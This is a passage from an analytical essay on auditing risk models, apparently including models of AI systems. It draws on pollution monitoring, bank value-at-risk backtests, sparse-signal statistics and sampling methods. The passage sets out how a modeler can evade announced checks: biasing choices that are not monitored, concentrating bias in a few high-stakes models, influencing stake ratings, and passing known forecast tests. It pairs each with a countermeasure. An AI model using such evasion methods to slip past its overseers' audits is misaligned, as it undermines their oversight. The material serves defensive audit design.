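2. The developer sees this plan and chooses how much effort mⱼ to put into reducing each harm. It minimizes the sum of ηⱼgⱼ over all harms plus the cost of its effort, where gⱼ is the harm that remains. It therefore has little reason to reduce a harm that the auditor barely observes.
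3. The auditor evaluates the outcome by the observability gap, which is the sum of wⱼ(1 − ηⱼ)gⱼ. The weight wⱼ is how much society cares about harm j.

We can apply this to modeling choices by treating each choice as a statistic, the bias left in it as the harm, and the variation among honest modelers as the noise.

The worked example has three harms of equal size, but the first matters three times as much as each of the others. Effort m reduces a harm to a fraction e^(−m) of its original size and costs m²/2, and a privacy budget of ε gives an informativeness of 1 − e^(−ε). The auditor has a total budget of 3. It can divide the follow-up and the privacy budget equally among the harms, or give the first harm 60 percent of the follow-up and 80 percent of the privacy budget.

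| | Equal allocation | Welfare-aware allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Observability scores | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Developer's effort | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Harm that remains | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Weighted harm that remains | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

The welfare-aware allocation reduces the gap by 17 percent but the weighted harm by only 5 percent. If the developer hadn't responded, the gap would have fallen by almost the same amount, to 2.73. So the improvement in the gap comes from watching the important harm more closely, not from the developer's response. The unweighted total of the three harms rises by 3 percent.

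The developer in this example also spends less than a tenth of the effort it could, so its effort limit doesn't bind. Its effort on the second and third harms falls because the auditor pays less attention to them, and would fall just as much if the first harm didn't exist. When the limit does bind, a change in attention to one harm generally affects the effort on all of them, as with the teachers. Burnat and Davidson prove that when the limit binds and two harms are equally large, a developer that responds to uneven observation leaves a larger gap than one that divides its effort equally. The proof requires that the less observable harm count at least as much in the gap as the other.

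Auditing in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best. In one counterexample, two harms have the same size and weight, so a proportional auditor would divide the privacy budget equally between their statistics. But one statistic becomes informative faster as its budget grows. Moving some of its budget to the slower statistic reduces the gap, because extra precision on the faster one adds little. The gain is small in this example, where moving a fifth of the faster statistic's budget lowers the gap by about 0.4 percent.

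The gains are larger in simulations, where an algorithm searches for a good allocation while accounting for how the developer will respond. Except at the tightest privacy budget, the resulting gap was 5 to 14 percent smaller than with equal allocation when all harms had the same weight, and 20 to 44 percent smaller when the weights differed. With differing weights, it was also 13 to 20 percent smaller than when the auditor allocated attention by weight.

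These results are theoretical or come from synthetic data. They assume that the auditor announces a fixed plan and that the developer responds optimally but can't tamper with the measurements. The auditor also has to know how hard it is for the developer to reduce each harm. An auditor of an AI modeler is unlikely to know the equivalent, which is how easily the modeler can bias each choice. The observability score isn't a probability of detection, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm goes undetected.

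### Air quality when the monitors are off

No one has tested whether real developers respond to an announced audit in this way, but there is good evidence from air pollution monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets limits on airborne particles. A 1993 estimate put the cost of running a monitoring site at about $41,000 a year for daily measurements and $21,000 for measurements every sixth day. Many sites therefore measured only every sixth day, on a calendar the EPA published in advance.

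Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle pollution on the days between monitored ones. The data cover 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and the five unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from each other. Weather or weekly routines are unlikely to explain a six-day cycle.

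Several comparisons suggest that people were responding to the monitoring. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the six-day calendar but where there was no legal limit to enforce. Zou also followed 490 places where a six-day site closed. The gap there was about 2.1 percent before the closure and disappeared afterward.

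The response was much larger than average when a county was close to violating the rules. The gap was more than 7 percent if the previous month's level of fine particles had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap if the level had been far below it. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the response. On monitored days, they were about 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

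When a site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have measured and changed little on the others, though the estimates of these changes are less precise than the estimate of the gap. Monitoring apparently made the air cleaner one day in six and didn't affect the other five, rather than moving pollution from monitored to unmonitored days. The regulator mistakenly treated the monitored days as typical. An auditor could make the same mistake by finding five benchmarked choices free of bias and assuming that the other 15 are too.

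Measuring more often may help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. But the EPA often chose the more frequent schedule for more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites aren't fully comparable. Zou also found signs of a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

A party that operates its own pollution monitors can decide when to run them. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a monitor in Jersey City that took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who learns about modeling choices only from the modeler's documentation depends on the modeler in much the same way, so it is better to read the choices from the code.

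### What to ask for when a model is too complex to read

An auditor who has the whole model may still understand only part of it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who can understand only a simplified description of a lender's prediction model, such as a formula with a few variables. They describe this as a multitask problem in which the regulator chooses which of the lender's hidden actions to observe.

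The regulator could require every lender to use a model simple enough to understand completely. Blattner and colleagues find this inefficient when the bias from the lender's incentives is small compared with the uncertainty about future conditions, because a simple model adapts poorly to new information. In their data on credit card borrowers, a neural network with 50 variables predicted defaults about 5 percent better than a simple model with 20.

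If the regulator allows complex models, it must decide what the explanations should cover. Many explanation tools try to describe a model's average behavior as accurately as possible. Blattner and colleagues show that this is generally inefficient, because a lender can distort a part of the model that has little effect on the average. A targeted explanation covers the parts the lender has a reason to distort. If the lender wants to distort only one feature and the regulator asks about that feature, the regulator can get the same model an honest lender would build.

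They tested this with a neural network that they deliberately distorted to increase the difference in predicted risk between minority and other borrowers. When the network also had to match an undistorted model's average explanation, the difference fell by more than 40 percent. When it had to match a targeted explanation instead, the difference fell by more than half, almost to the level the regulator wanted. The targeted explanation included variables closely related to group membership, so the network couldn't use them to hide the distortion.

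In this theory, the regulator announces the audit before the lender builds the model, so a targeted audit doesn't have to be secret. But the guarantee holds only if the explanation covers every feature that the lender wants to distort. An auditor of risk models knows which direction the bias would take, but the modeler can produce it through many modeling choices.

An auditor who can study only five choices in a model should therefore study the five that do most to make the system look safe. The auditor can find them without trusting the modeler's account, by resetting each choice in turn and rerunning the model. Every honest model will also have some choices that make the system look safer. With 20 equal and independent choices, the five most favorable ones together move an honest result by about 1.4 spreads on average. The auditor should compare the combined effect of the modeler's five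 with that of the five most favorable choices in neutral models, and treat only the excess as evidence of bias.

### Drawing choices at random

If the auditor randomly selects which choices to check after the modeler has delivered its models, the modeler can't know beforehand which choices are safe to manipulate. According to Zou, the EPA used a fixed calendar partly because a random one would have cost more to administer. For an auditor who reruns code, random selection adds almost no expense.

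Suppose the auditor makes a new random draw of 5 of the 20 listed choices each year and checks them in all 400 models. If a modeler's bias is in one choice, there is a 75 percent chance that the year's draw misses it. If the bias is in four choices, the chance that the draw misses all four is 28 percent. A bias that stays in the same single choice has about a 24 percent chance of being missed five years in a row.

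Drawing five choices separately for each model works better. The auditor still makes 2,000 checks, but now checks each of the 20 choices in about 100 models. This would almost certainly reveal a bias of 0.2 in any one choice, even with a stricter threshold to allow for 20 tests. However, the auditor needs a benchmark for each of the 20 choices instead of only five.

Neither kind of draw is very good at finding a bias that the modeler spreads evenly across the choices. If each of the 20 choices has a bias of 0.01, a test that combines all 2,000 checks detects it 64 percent of the time. The pooled test on final results detects the same total bias 99 percent of the time, so the checks on single choices should supplement that test, not replace it.

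### Finding choices that nobody listed

Random draws cover only the choices on the auditor's list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) presents a method that uses language models to build this list from existing analyses, without starting from fixed categories. People review the uncertain cases.

The method first divides each script into lines that carry out a decision and lines that don't, and links each decision to any sentence in the written report that describes it. It then groups decisions that different analysts described in different words, counting two as the same option if swapping them wouldn't change what the analysis did. Finally, it groups competing options into "forks", each a single question with several possible answers. Two options belong to different forks if a language model judges that a competent analyst could reasonably use both in one script.

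Balaji and colleagues applied this to 223 analyses of the question about soccer referees and red cards. AI analysts from the experiment by Bertran and colleagues had written 204 of them, and human teams the other 19. The analyses contained almost 4,000 decisions, or about 18 each, so a list of 20 would be about the right length for a single analysis. Across all the analyses, however, the decisions belonged to 317 different forks. Only 17 of these forks came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided the analysts substantially.

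Lists written by people missed many decision points. Bertran and colleagues used a codebook of eleven decision points, and ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91 percent of them. But 60 percent of the most common decision points that ForkSCOPE found were not in the codebook, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. A modeler could bias the choice made at any of these missing points without affecting a measurement based on the codebook.

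Written reports also described the code incompletely. From the reports alone, Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI analysts' scripts and 53 percent of those in the human teams' scripts. Between 7 and 9 percent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. This range is uncertain because it roughly doubled when they used a different language model to read the analyses.

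The common forks are fairly stable. When the researchers reran the whole procedure from scratch, all 40 forks that occurred in more than ten analyses reappeared. The rare ones varied between runs, and the total number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317 on identical input. Processing the 223 analyses cost $804, so 400 models of similar length would cost about $1,400.

An auditor would have difficulty using this method on the 400 risk models in the running example because they answer different questions, whereas all 223 analyses answered the same question with the same data. The auditor would probably have to build the list from neutral models of each question, or from families of similar questions. The study also didn't test authors who try to hide a choice. An auditor can see that a modeler left something out, such as a failure mode, only if other analysts include it.

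A longer list also leaves fewer checks for each fork. With 2,000 checks a year, the auditor could check each of 17 important forks in about 118 models, but each of 317 forks in about six. So the auditor may be unable to benchmark the rare forks one at a time, even after learning that they exist.

Even a complete list of choices may not explain the results. Balaji and colleagues used 36 forks to predict the outcomes of held-out analyses. The forks explained about 29 percent of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, but only 8 percent in the size of the estimated effect. Their prediction method may have missed interactions between choices. They also cite the study of human teams and immigration, where the choices researchers identified explained 2.6 percent of the variance in results and 95.2 percent remained unexplained.

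### Rebuilding the whole model

A deep review covers every choice, listed or not, because the auditor compares only the final results. If the expert who rebuilds the model reuses any of the modeler's work, such as the list of failure modes, bias in that part will affect both results and cancel out of the comparison.

The disadvantages are cost and noise, because the expert's result also differs from the modeler's for honest reasons. In the original study of soccer referees, which Balaji and colleagues cite, 29 human teams with the same data reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. If honest differences give the expert's and the modeler's results a standard deviation of 1 each, the average difference over 20 deep reviews has a standard error of 0.32, and the auditor would detect a bias of 0.2 only 16 percent of the time.

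The table compares the four kinds of check, assuming 20 equal and independent listed choices and no bias shared with the benchmarks. Each check has an overall false-positive rate of 5 percent.

| Check | Choices covered | Smallest bias detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Five listed choices, drawn once for all 400 models | Five of the 20 | 0.04, if it is in one drawn choice |
| Five listed choices, drawn separately for each model | All 20 | 0.08, if it is in one choice |
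| Final results of 400 models against exact reference estimates | All, including unlisted ones | 0.12 |
| Deep reviews of 20 models | All, including unlisted ones | 0.79 |

The third row treats its reference estimates as exact, though they come from rebuilding the models. If an AI analyst rebuilt each of the 400 models once, with its own honest spread of 1, the smallest detectable bias would be about 0.18. That is still much better than 20 deep reviews can do, as long as the AI analyst doesn't share the modeler's bias.

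An auditor who has reference estimates can combine them with the checks on single choices. Suppose the auditor resets the five benchmarked choices in every model to the usual options before comparing the final results with the reference estimates. This removes the honest variation from those choices, so the standard deviation of the remaining deviations falls from 1 to about 0.87. If the modeler has moved its whole bias of 0.2 into the other 15 choices, the bias is now slightly easier to detect, because the average deviation is 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 4.

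## Sampling for rare cases with high stakes

The checks described so far work best on a bias that recurs in many models. A modeler can instead be honest in almost every model and make only a few look much safer, in cases where a wrong answer does great harm. Suppose the modeler in the running example is honest in 396 models and makes the other four, all among the 40 with high stakes, look safer by 2 honest spreads each. If one spread is a factor of three, the modeler underestimates each of the four failure probabilities by a factor of nine.

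Such a bias can easily change which systems are approved. If approval requires a result one spread safer than the honest average, then on average fewer than one of these four systems would pass with honest models, but more than three would pass with the biased models.

### Averages and outliers

The four biased models add 8 spreads to the total deviation. The pooled statistic z divides this total by √400, so the bias raises z by 0.4 on average. The pooled test flags the modeler about 11 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an honest one.

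An outlier test looks at each model separately, so the 396 honest results don't dilute the four biased ones. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent, the auditor can use a Bonferroni correction and allow each model a rate of 0.05/400, or 0.0125 percent. The threshold for a single deviation then rises from 1.64 to 3.66. A result with a bias of 2 exceeds it about 4.8 percent of the time, so the test catches at least one of the four with probability

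1 − (1 − 0.048)⁴ ≈ 0.18

A lower threshold would flag more biased models but also many more honest ones. About nine of the 396 honest results should deviate by 2 or more towards safety by chance, and the auditor can't distinguish the four biased models from those nine by their deviations.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study when any test can detect a few weak effects among many results. One of their examples is covert communication on a few unknown radio frequencies. Under the null hypothesis, each of n results comes from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the alternative, a fraction ε of the results has mean μ instead. They write the fraction and the shift as

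ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

Here β measures how rare the effects are. If β is 1/2, about √n of the n results are biased, or 20 when n is 400. If β is 1, only one is. The number r measures how strong the effects are. If r is 1, the shift is about as large as the most extreme deviation expected among n honest results.

For each β there is a detection boundary ρ(β):

- ρ(β) = β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
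- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1

If r is above the boundary, the error rates of the best test shrink to zero as n grows. If r is below it, every test eventually does no better than guessing.

For four biased models in 400, β is about 0.77 and the boundary is at r = 0.27, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.8 spreads. In this range, the boundary for k biased results simplifies to

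μ = √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k)

The first term approximates the largest of n honest deviations, and the second approximates how far the largest of k biased results lies above their mean. So the bias becomes detectable roughly when the most extreme biased result reaches the most extreme honest one. With n = 400 and k = 4, the detection threshold is 3.46 − 1.67 ≈ 1.8.

A shift of 2 is above this boundary, but the result describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it is only a guide for 400 models. The honest and biased distributions overlap so much that, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, even the best test using only the 400 deviations flags this modeler about 30 percent of the time. Donoho and Jin warn that the samples needed close to the boundary can be enormous.

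### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test is the best test in this setting, but it requires the auditor to know how many models are biased and by how much. Donoho and Jin show that a statistic called higher criticism reaches the same boundary without that knowledge. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a psychologist proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average at the 5 percent level.

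Tukey suggested measuring whether the number of significant results is larger than expected. Donoho and Jin do this at many significance levels and take the largest excess. The auditor first converts each deviation into a p-value, the probability that an honest result would look at least as safe, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, the statistic is

HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

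The maximum covers only the smaller p-values, for example the lowest half. The table shows what the four biased models contribute at several levels.

| Significance level | Deviation needed | Results expected if all are honest | Results expected with four biased models | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4 | 5.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
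| 0.0125% | 3.66 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The evidence is strongest at deviations of a little over 3, well beyond the bias of 2. Biased results are rare that far out, but honest ones are rarer. Even there, the average excess is less than one standard deviation.

The threshold for the statistic must also be high. For very large n, Donoho and Jin give a critical value of about √(2 ln ln n), which would be 1.9 for 400 models. But a single very small p-value can produce a large HC by chance. According to their approximation, the smallest p-value alone raises the statistic above 4.2 in about 5 percent of honest samples. They therefore recommend a version that ignores levels below 1/n. In this example, the excess at 1/n is still 0.83 standard deviations, so the restriction loses little.

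Higher criticism has no theoretical advantage over the outlier test here, because a test based on the single largest deviation has the same boundary when β is above 3/4. Higher criticism is better when more models are biased and each bias is smaller. With ten biased models in 400, for instance, its boundary is a shift of 1.2, compared with 1.3 for the outlier test. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up the evidence from all the models and fails throughout this range for much the same reason as the pooled test.

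### Testing the high-stakes models separately

The tests so far don't use the fact that all four biased models have high stakes. An auditor who knows which 40 models have high stakes can test those separately. Fewer honest results then dilute the bias, and the outlier test needs to correct for only 40 comparisons.

| Bias in each of the four models | Pooled test, all 400 | Outlier test, all 400 | Pooled test, 40 high-stakes | Outlier test, 40 high-stakes |
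|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 spread | 7% | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 spreads | 11% | 18% | 35% | 49% |
| 3 spreads | 15% | 69% | 60% | 93% |
| 4 spreads | 20% | 98% | 81% | over 99% |

The outlier test columns give the probability of catching at least one of the four biased models. At a bias of 2 spreads, knowing the stakes raises this probability from 18 to 49 percent, more than any statistic could achieve from the 400 deviations alone.

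Pooling over several years also helps. If the modeler biases four high-stakes models by 2 spreads every year, the pooled test on high-stakes models alone detects the bias 88 percent of the time after five years and 99 percent after ten. The same test on all the models reaches only 35 percent after ten years. But the auditor needs ten years of models from the same modeler, and references that aren't unusually cautious for high-stakes models. After ten years, 40 biased models may have led to decisions.

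### Choosing which models to rebuild

A deep review can reveal more than a deviation, but the auditor can afford only 20 of them. If the auditor draws the 20 uniformly from all 400 models, the probability that they miss all four biased ones is

(380/400) × (379/399) × (378/398) × (377/397) ≈ 0.81

The reviews therefore include at least one biased model only 19 percent of the time. Reserving some reviews for the high-stakes models raises that chance considerably.

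| How the auditor draws 20 reviews | Includes a biased model if all four have high stakes | Includes a biased model if none of the four does |
|---|---|---|
| All from the 400 models | 19% | 19% |
| Ten from the 40 high-stakes models, ten from the rest | 70% | 11% |
| All from the 40 high-stakes models | 95% | 0% |

Auditors call the split in the middle row stratification. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, allows it. Under both standards, the results for one group support conclusions only about that group. Ten clean reviews of high-stakes models would therefore support no conclusion about the other 360 models.

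The auditor can do better by using the deviations to choose which models to review, for example by taking the ten high-stakes models that look safest compared with their reference estimates. With exact references, these ten include between three and four of the biased models on average. Even if each reference comes from a single honest modeler, the ten include at least one biased model about 99 percent of the time.

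Such a selection no longer represents the rest of the high-stakes models. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) offers a method that could help. An auditor estimates what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated, and can choose which transactions to check using predictions, such as those from an AI system. The method weights each checked transaction according to its probability of selection, so the estimate stays valid even when some transactions are much more likely to be checked than others. It also learns to ignore predictions that turn out to be uninformative. An auditor of risk models could use deviations from the reference estimates as the predictions, as long as every model keeps some known chance of review.

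### Sampling in proportion to the stake

Two groups are too crude when stakes may differ by factors of a hundred. Financial auditors face a similar problem with accounts of very different sizes, and often use monetary-unit sampling, which samples individual dollars instead of accounts. The US government's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (GAO, 2026) includes example documentation for this method.

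Suppose a company's customers owe it $1 million and the auditor wants 20 selections. The auditor lists the accounts and divides the total by 20 to get an interval of $50,000. Starting from a random dollar within the first $50,000, the auditor selects every 50,000th dollar and examines the account that contains it. An account of $5,000 has a 10 percent chance of selection, and an account of $50,000 or more is certain to be selected.

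This is a form of sampling with probability proportional to size. More generally, the "size" is an upper bound on the error in an item. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the same approach for batches of ballots, and notes that in financial auditing the bound is the reported value of the account. It adds that errors in both fields are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make standard statistical approximations very inaccurate.

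For risk models, the auditor can replace dollars with a stake score sᵢ for each model. With 20 reviews, the chance that model i is selected is

πᵢ = 20 sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₀₀)

as long as no score is large enough to push this above 1. If the 40 high-stakes models score 10 and the others score 1, the scores add up to 760. Each high-stakes model then has a 26 percent chance of review, and each of the others has a 2.6 percent chance. The reviews include at least one of the four biased models a little over 70 percent of the time, about the same as with the even split. If the high-stakes models score 100, the figure rises to over 90 percent, but fewer than two reviews on average go to the other 360 models.

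The average deviation in such a sample also estimates the average bias weighted by stake, which is closer to what the auditor cares about than the plain average. But 20 reviews are too few to estimate it well. With scores of 10 and 1, the four biased models raise the weighted average by 0.11 spreads, while the standard error is 0.32. Here, weighting helps by including the right models in the sample, and the reviews still have to identify the bias.

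### When the modeler influences the stake ratings

Stake-weighted sampling can do worse than uniform sampling if the modeler influences the ratings. Suppose the auditor relies on the modeler's description of what could go wrong and rates the four biased models as low-stakes. If ten reviews go to the remaining 36 high-stakes models and ten to the other 364, the chance of including a biased model falls from 70 percent to 11 percent. Twenty reviews sampled uniformly would have given 19 percent.

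Monetary-unit sampling has the same weakness. According to HighBond's software documentation, *Monetary unit sampling*, the method works best when overstatements are more likely than understatements and no item has a value of zero. The extra dollars in an overstated account make it more likely to be selected, while an understated account is less likely to be selected and an account recorded at zero cannot be selected.

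The most important errors in a risk model could easily behave like understated accounts. A model that omits a way for a system to fail may underestimate both the probability and the size of the harm. If the auditor calculates the stake from the model's own estimate of harm, this underestimate makes the model less likely to be reviewed.

The auditor should therefore rate the stakes from facts that don't depend on the model, such as what the system controls and how many people a failure could reach. Checking a rating takes much less work than rebuilding a model. If the auditor independently re-rates 100 of the 364 models rated as low-stakes, there is about a 72 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the four. Re-rating all 400 would be better if the auditor has the resources. A minimum stake score also gives every model some chance of review.

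### What a review must find

A reviewer can examine a biased model and still miss the bias. AUASB distinguishes the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample from "non-sampling risk", which includes failing to recognize a misstatement in an item the auditor examined. If an expert recognizes a biased model half the time, the even split has a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the four biased models but only about a 42 percent chance of detecting one.

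A single difference between the expert's result and the modeler's is weak evidence of bias, because these differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 even when the modeler is honest. A test on one reviewed model at the 5 percent level detects a bias of 2 about 41 percent of the time. But with 20 such tests a year, the auditor would flag an honest modeler in almost two years out of three. After a correction for 20 comparisons, the test detects the same bias in a reviewed model only 8 percent of the time.

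More experts would not solve this. Even if the auditor knew the exact average of all competent modelers' results, the corrected test would detect the bias in a reviewed model only about 21 percent of the time, because an honest modeler's result can also be far from that average.

So the expert has to find out why the results differ, for example by resetting the modeler's choices one at a time. If the 20 listed choices contribute equally to the honest spread, a bias of 2 in a single choice is about nine times the standard deviation of that choice's honest effect, and the expert would almost certainly notice it. If the same bias is spread evenly across all 20 choices, each contributes only 0.1, which looks ordinary.

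In that case, the modeler's other work is a more useful comparison, because the 396 models it built honestly show what it normally does. If its own results on comparable questions vary half as much as results vary between modelers, a bias of 2 honest spreads is four of its own standard deviations. The expert should look for choices the modeler makes in the high-stakes model but not in similar low-stakes ones, then check whether anything about the system justifies the difference.

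The working record may show the bias more directly. If the bias of 2 came from picking the most favorable of several independent drafts, the modeler would have needed about 27 drafts on average for each biased model. An auditor with complete logs could see that the modeler made many more drafts in these four cases than in the others. High stakes can justify some extra drafts, so the expert should also check whether the modeler stopped when the model became more accurate or when the result became more favorable.

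Once a review finds a biased model, the auditor should look for more. AUASB suggests that when several misstatements share a feature, the auditor can check every item with that feature, and warns that such misstatements may be intentional. For risk models, the obvious feature is high stakes, so one confirmed case is a good reason to rebuild the unreviewed high-stakes models. A developer may argue that the case was a one-off, but AUASB allows auditors to treat a misstatement as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest.

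### Waiting for failures

The auditor might hope that outcomes will eventually expose an optimistic model. For rare failures, this takes far too long. Suppose a system runs n times without failing, and each run has an independent probability p of failure. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at 95 percent confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is roughly p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

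If each of the 40 high-stakes systems operates for a year without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of about 7.5 percent a year for their average failure rate. Ten such years would lower the limit to 0.75 percent. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 years, the auditor would need about 30,000 system-years without a failure.

The four biased models are hardly easier to expose. If their estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000 a year and the true rate is nine times that, the four systems would need about 3,300 years of combined operation to have a 95 percent chance of at least one failure. Even then, a failure wouldn't prove the models wrong, because there would be a 28 percent chance of at least one in that time if their estimate were correct.

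### A year of trading days

Banks' trading models are much easier to audit, because their predictions can be checked against an outcome every working day. A 99 percent value at risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors compare a bank's daily results with its reported figure and count the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced this backtest in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

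An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, where supervisors have little reason for concern. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each result, assuming that days are independent.

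| True coverage of the model | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Probability of the green zone |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

If a model's true coverage is 98 percent, losses exceed its value at risk twice as often as they should, but the model stays in the green zone 44 percent of the time. If daily results follow a bell-shaped distribution, a bank gets this coverage by reporting a value at risk about 12 percent too low.

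A stricter cut-off would catch more of these models, but it would also wrongly reject more models that are accurate. If supervisors rejected every model with three or more exceptions, they would accept a model with 98 percent coverage only 12 percent of the time, but they would also reject 46 percent of accurate models. The Basel Committee concludes that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses three zones.

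The rule of three applies here as well. A year of daily outcomes without exceptions gives an upper limit of 3/250, or 1.2 percent of days, which is too high to show that a model meets its target of 1 percent.

### Banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to check whether banks report less risk when capital is scarce. Their main sample covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations. Exceptions are a useful measure of under-reporting because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred.

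The banks' models failed mostly during the financial crisis, when accurate risk estimates mattered most. The banks averaged 1.52 exceptions per quarter in 2007–2009, compared with 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Over the whole period, they averaged 0.54, slightly fewer than the 0.63 expected from accurate models, so an auditor who looked only at this average would have found nothing wrong.

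Market turmoil explains part of this increase, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter. Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank reported a value at risk about 20 percent lower than a truthful bank would have.

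The relationship between lower equity and more exceptions was stronger where underreporting saved more or did more damage. It was concentrated among banks with large trading businesses and was almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5 percent. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a decrease of one standard deviation in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. Plosser and Santos found a similar concentration in large and risky loans.

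An alternative explanation is that the banks that lost capital in the crisis also had the worst models. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the zones then called green and yellow. A bank that already expects to land in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions, but model quality should not change abruptly at the boundary. Banks with zero to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. Among banks closer to the boundary, those with two or three past exceptions averaged 0.50 and those with four to seven averaged 2.48.

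This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. The yellow group has only 24 observations, and a bank with many past exceptions may have a bad model that keeps failing. The link between low equity and later exceptions was also stronger in the yellow group, which fits deliberate underreporting better than a bad model does, but the difference was only marginally significant in the full sample.

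Begley and colleagues also looked for the modeling choices responsible. Reported value at risk normally rises after markets become more volatile, but it rose less when a bank had little equity. This suggests banks used their freedom in estimating volatility to report less risk, although the researchers could not see the models.

Before the crisis, banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter. If daily results followed a bell curve, an average bank could have reported a fifth less risk and still had fewer exceptions than an accurate model would produce. This suggests that a backtest in calm markets can miss a bias that leads to large losses once conditions change.

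## Hiding, randomizing and fixing parts of the audit in advance

Most of the checks described so far become weaker if the modeler knows which models, choices or reference estimates the auditor will use. The auditor can keep these secret, but secrets tend to leak, and a secret test is hard to defend to a modeler who disputes a flag. The auditor can instead publish the rules and draw some of these at random once the models are finished, so that there is nothing to leak beforehand. The auditor can also require the modeler to commit to a plan before seeing any results, and to its finished models before the draw.

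How much of the audit must stay secret depends partly on how good a fully public test can be. Economists and statisticians have studied public tests of forecasters, with discouraging results.

### Passing a known test without knowledge

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts 30 percent, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

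Their method adjusts to past errors and picks each forecast partly at random. The randomness is essential because any forecaster with a fixed rule would be badly calibrated if it rained on exactly the days when the forecast was below 50 percent. Random forecasts avoid this as long as the weather can't depend on the random draw.

Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to every test that meets three conditions:

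- The test ends after a fixed number of days.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance.
- A forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are.

For any such test, an ignorant forecaster can also pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew which probabilities nature was using, she could report them and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of forecasts gives the same guarantee without that knowledge. Choosing the test at random from a published list doesn't help the tester, because the same argument applies to the average probability of passing.

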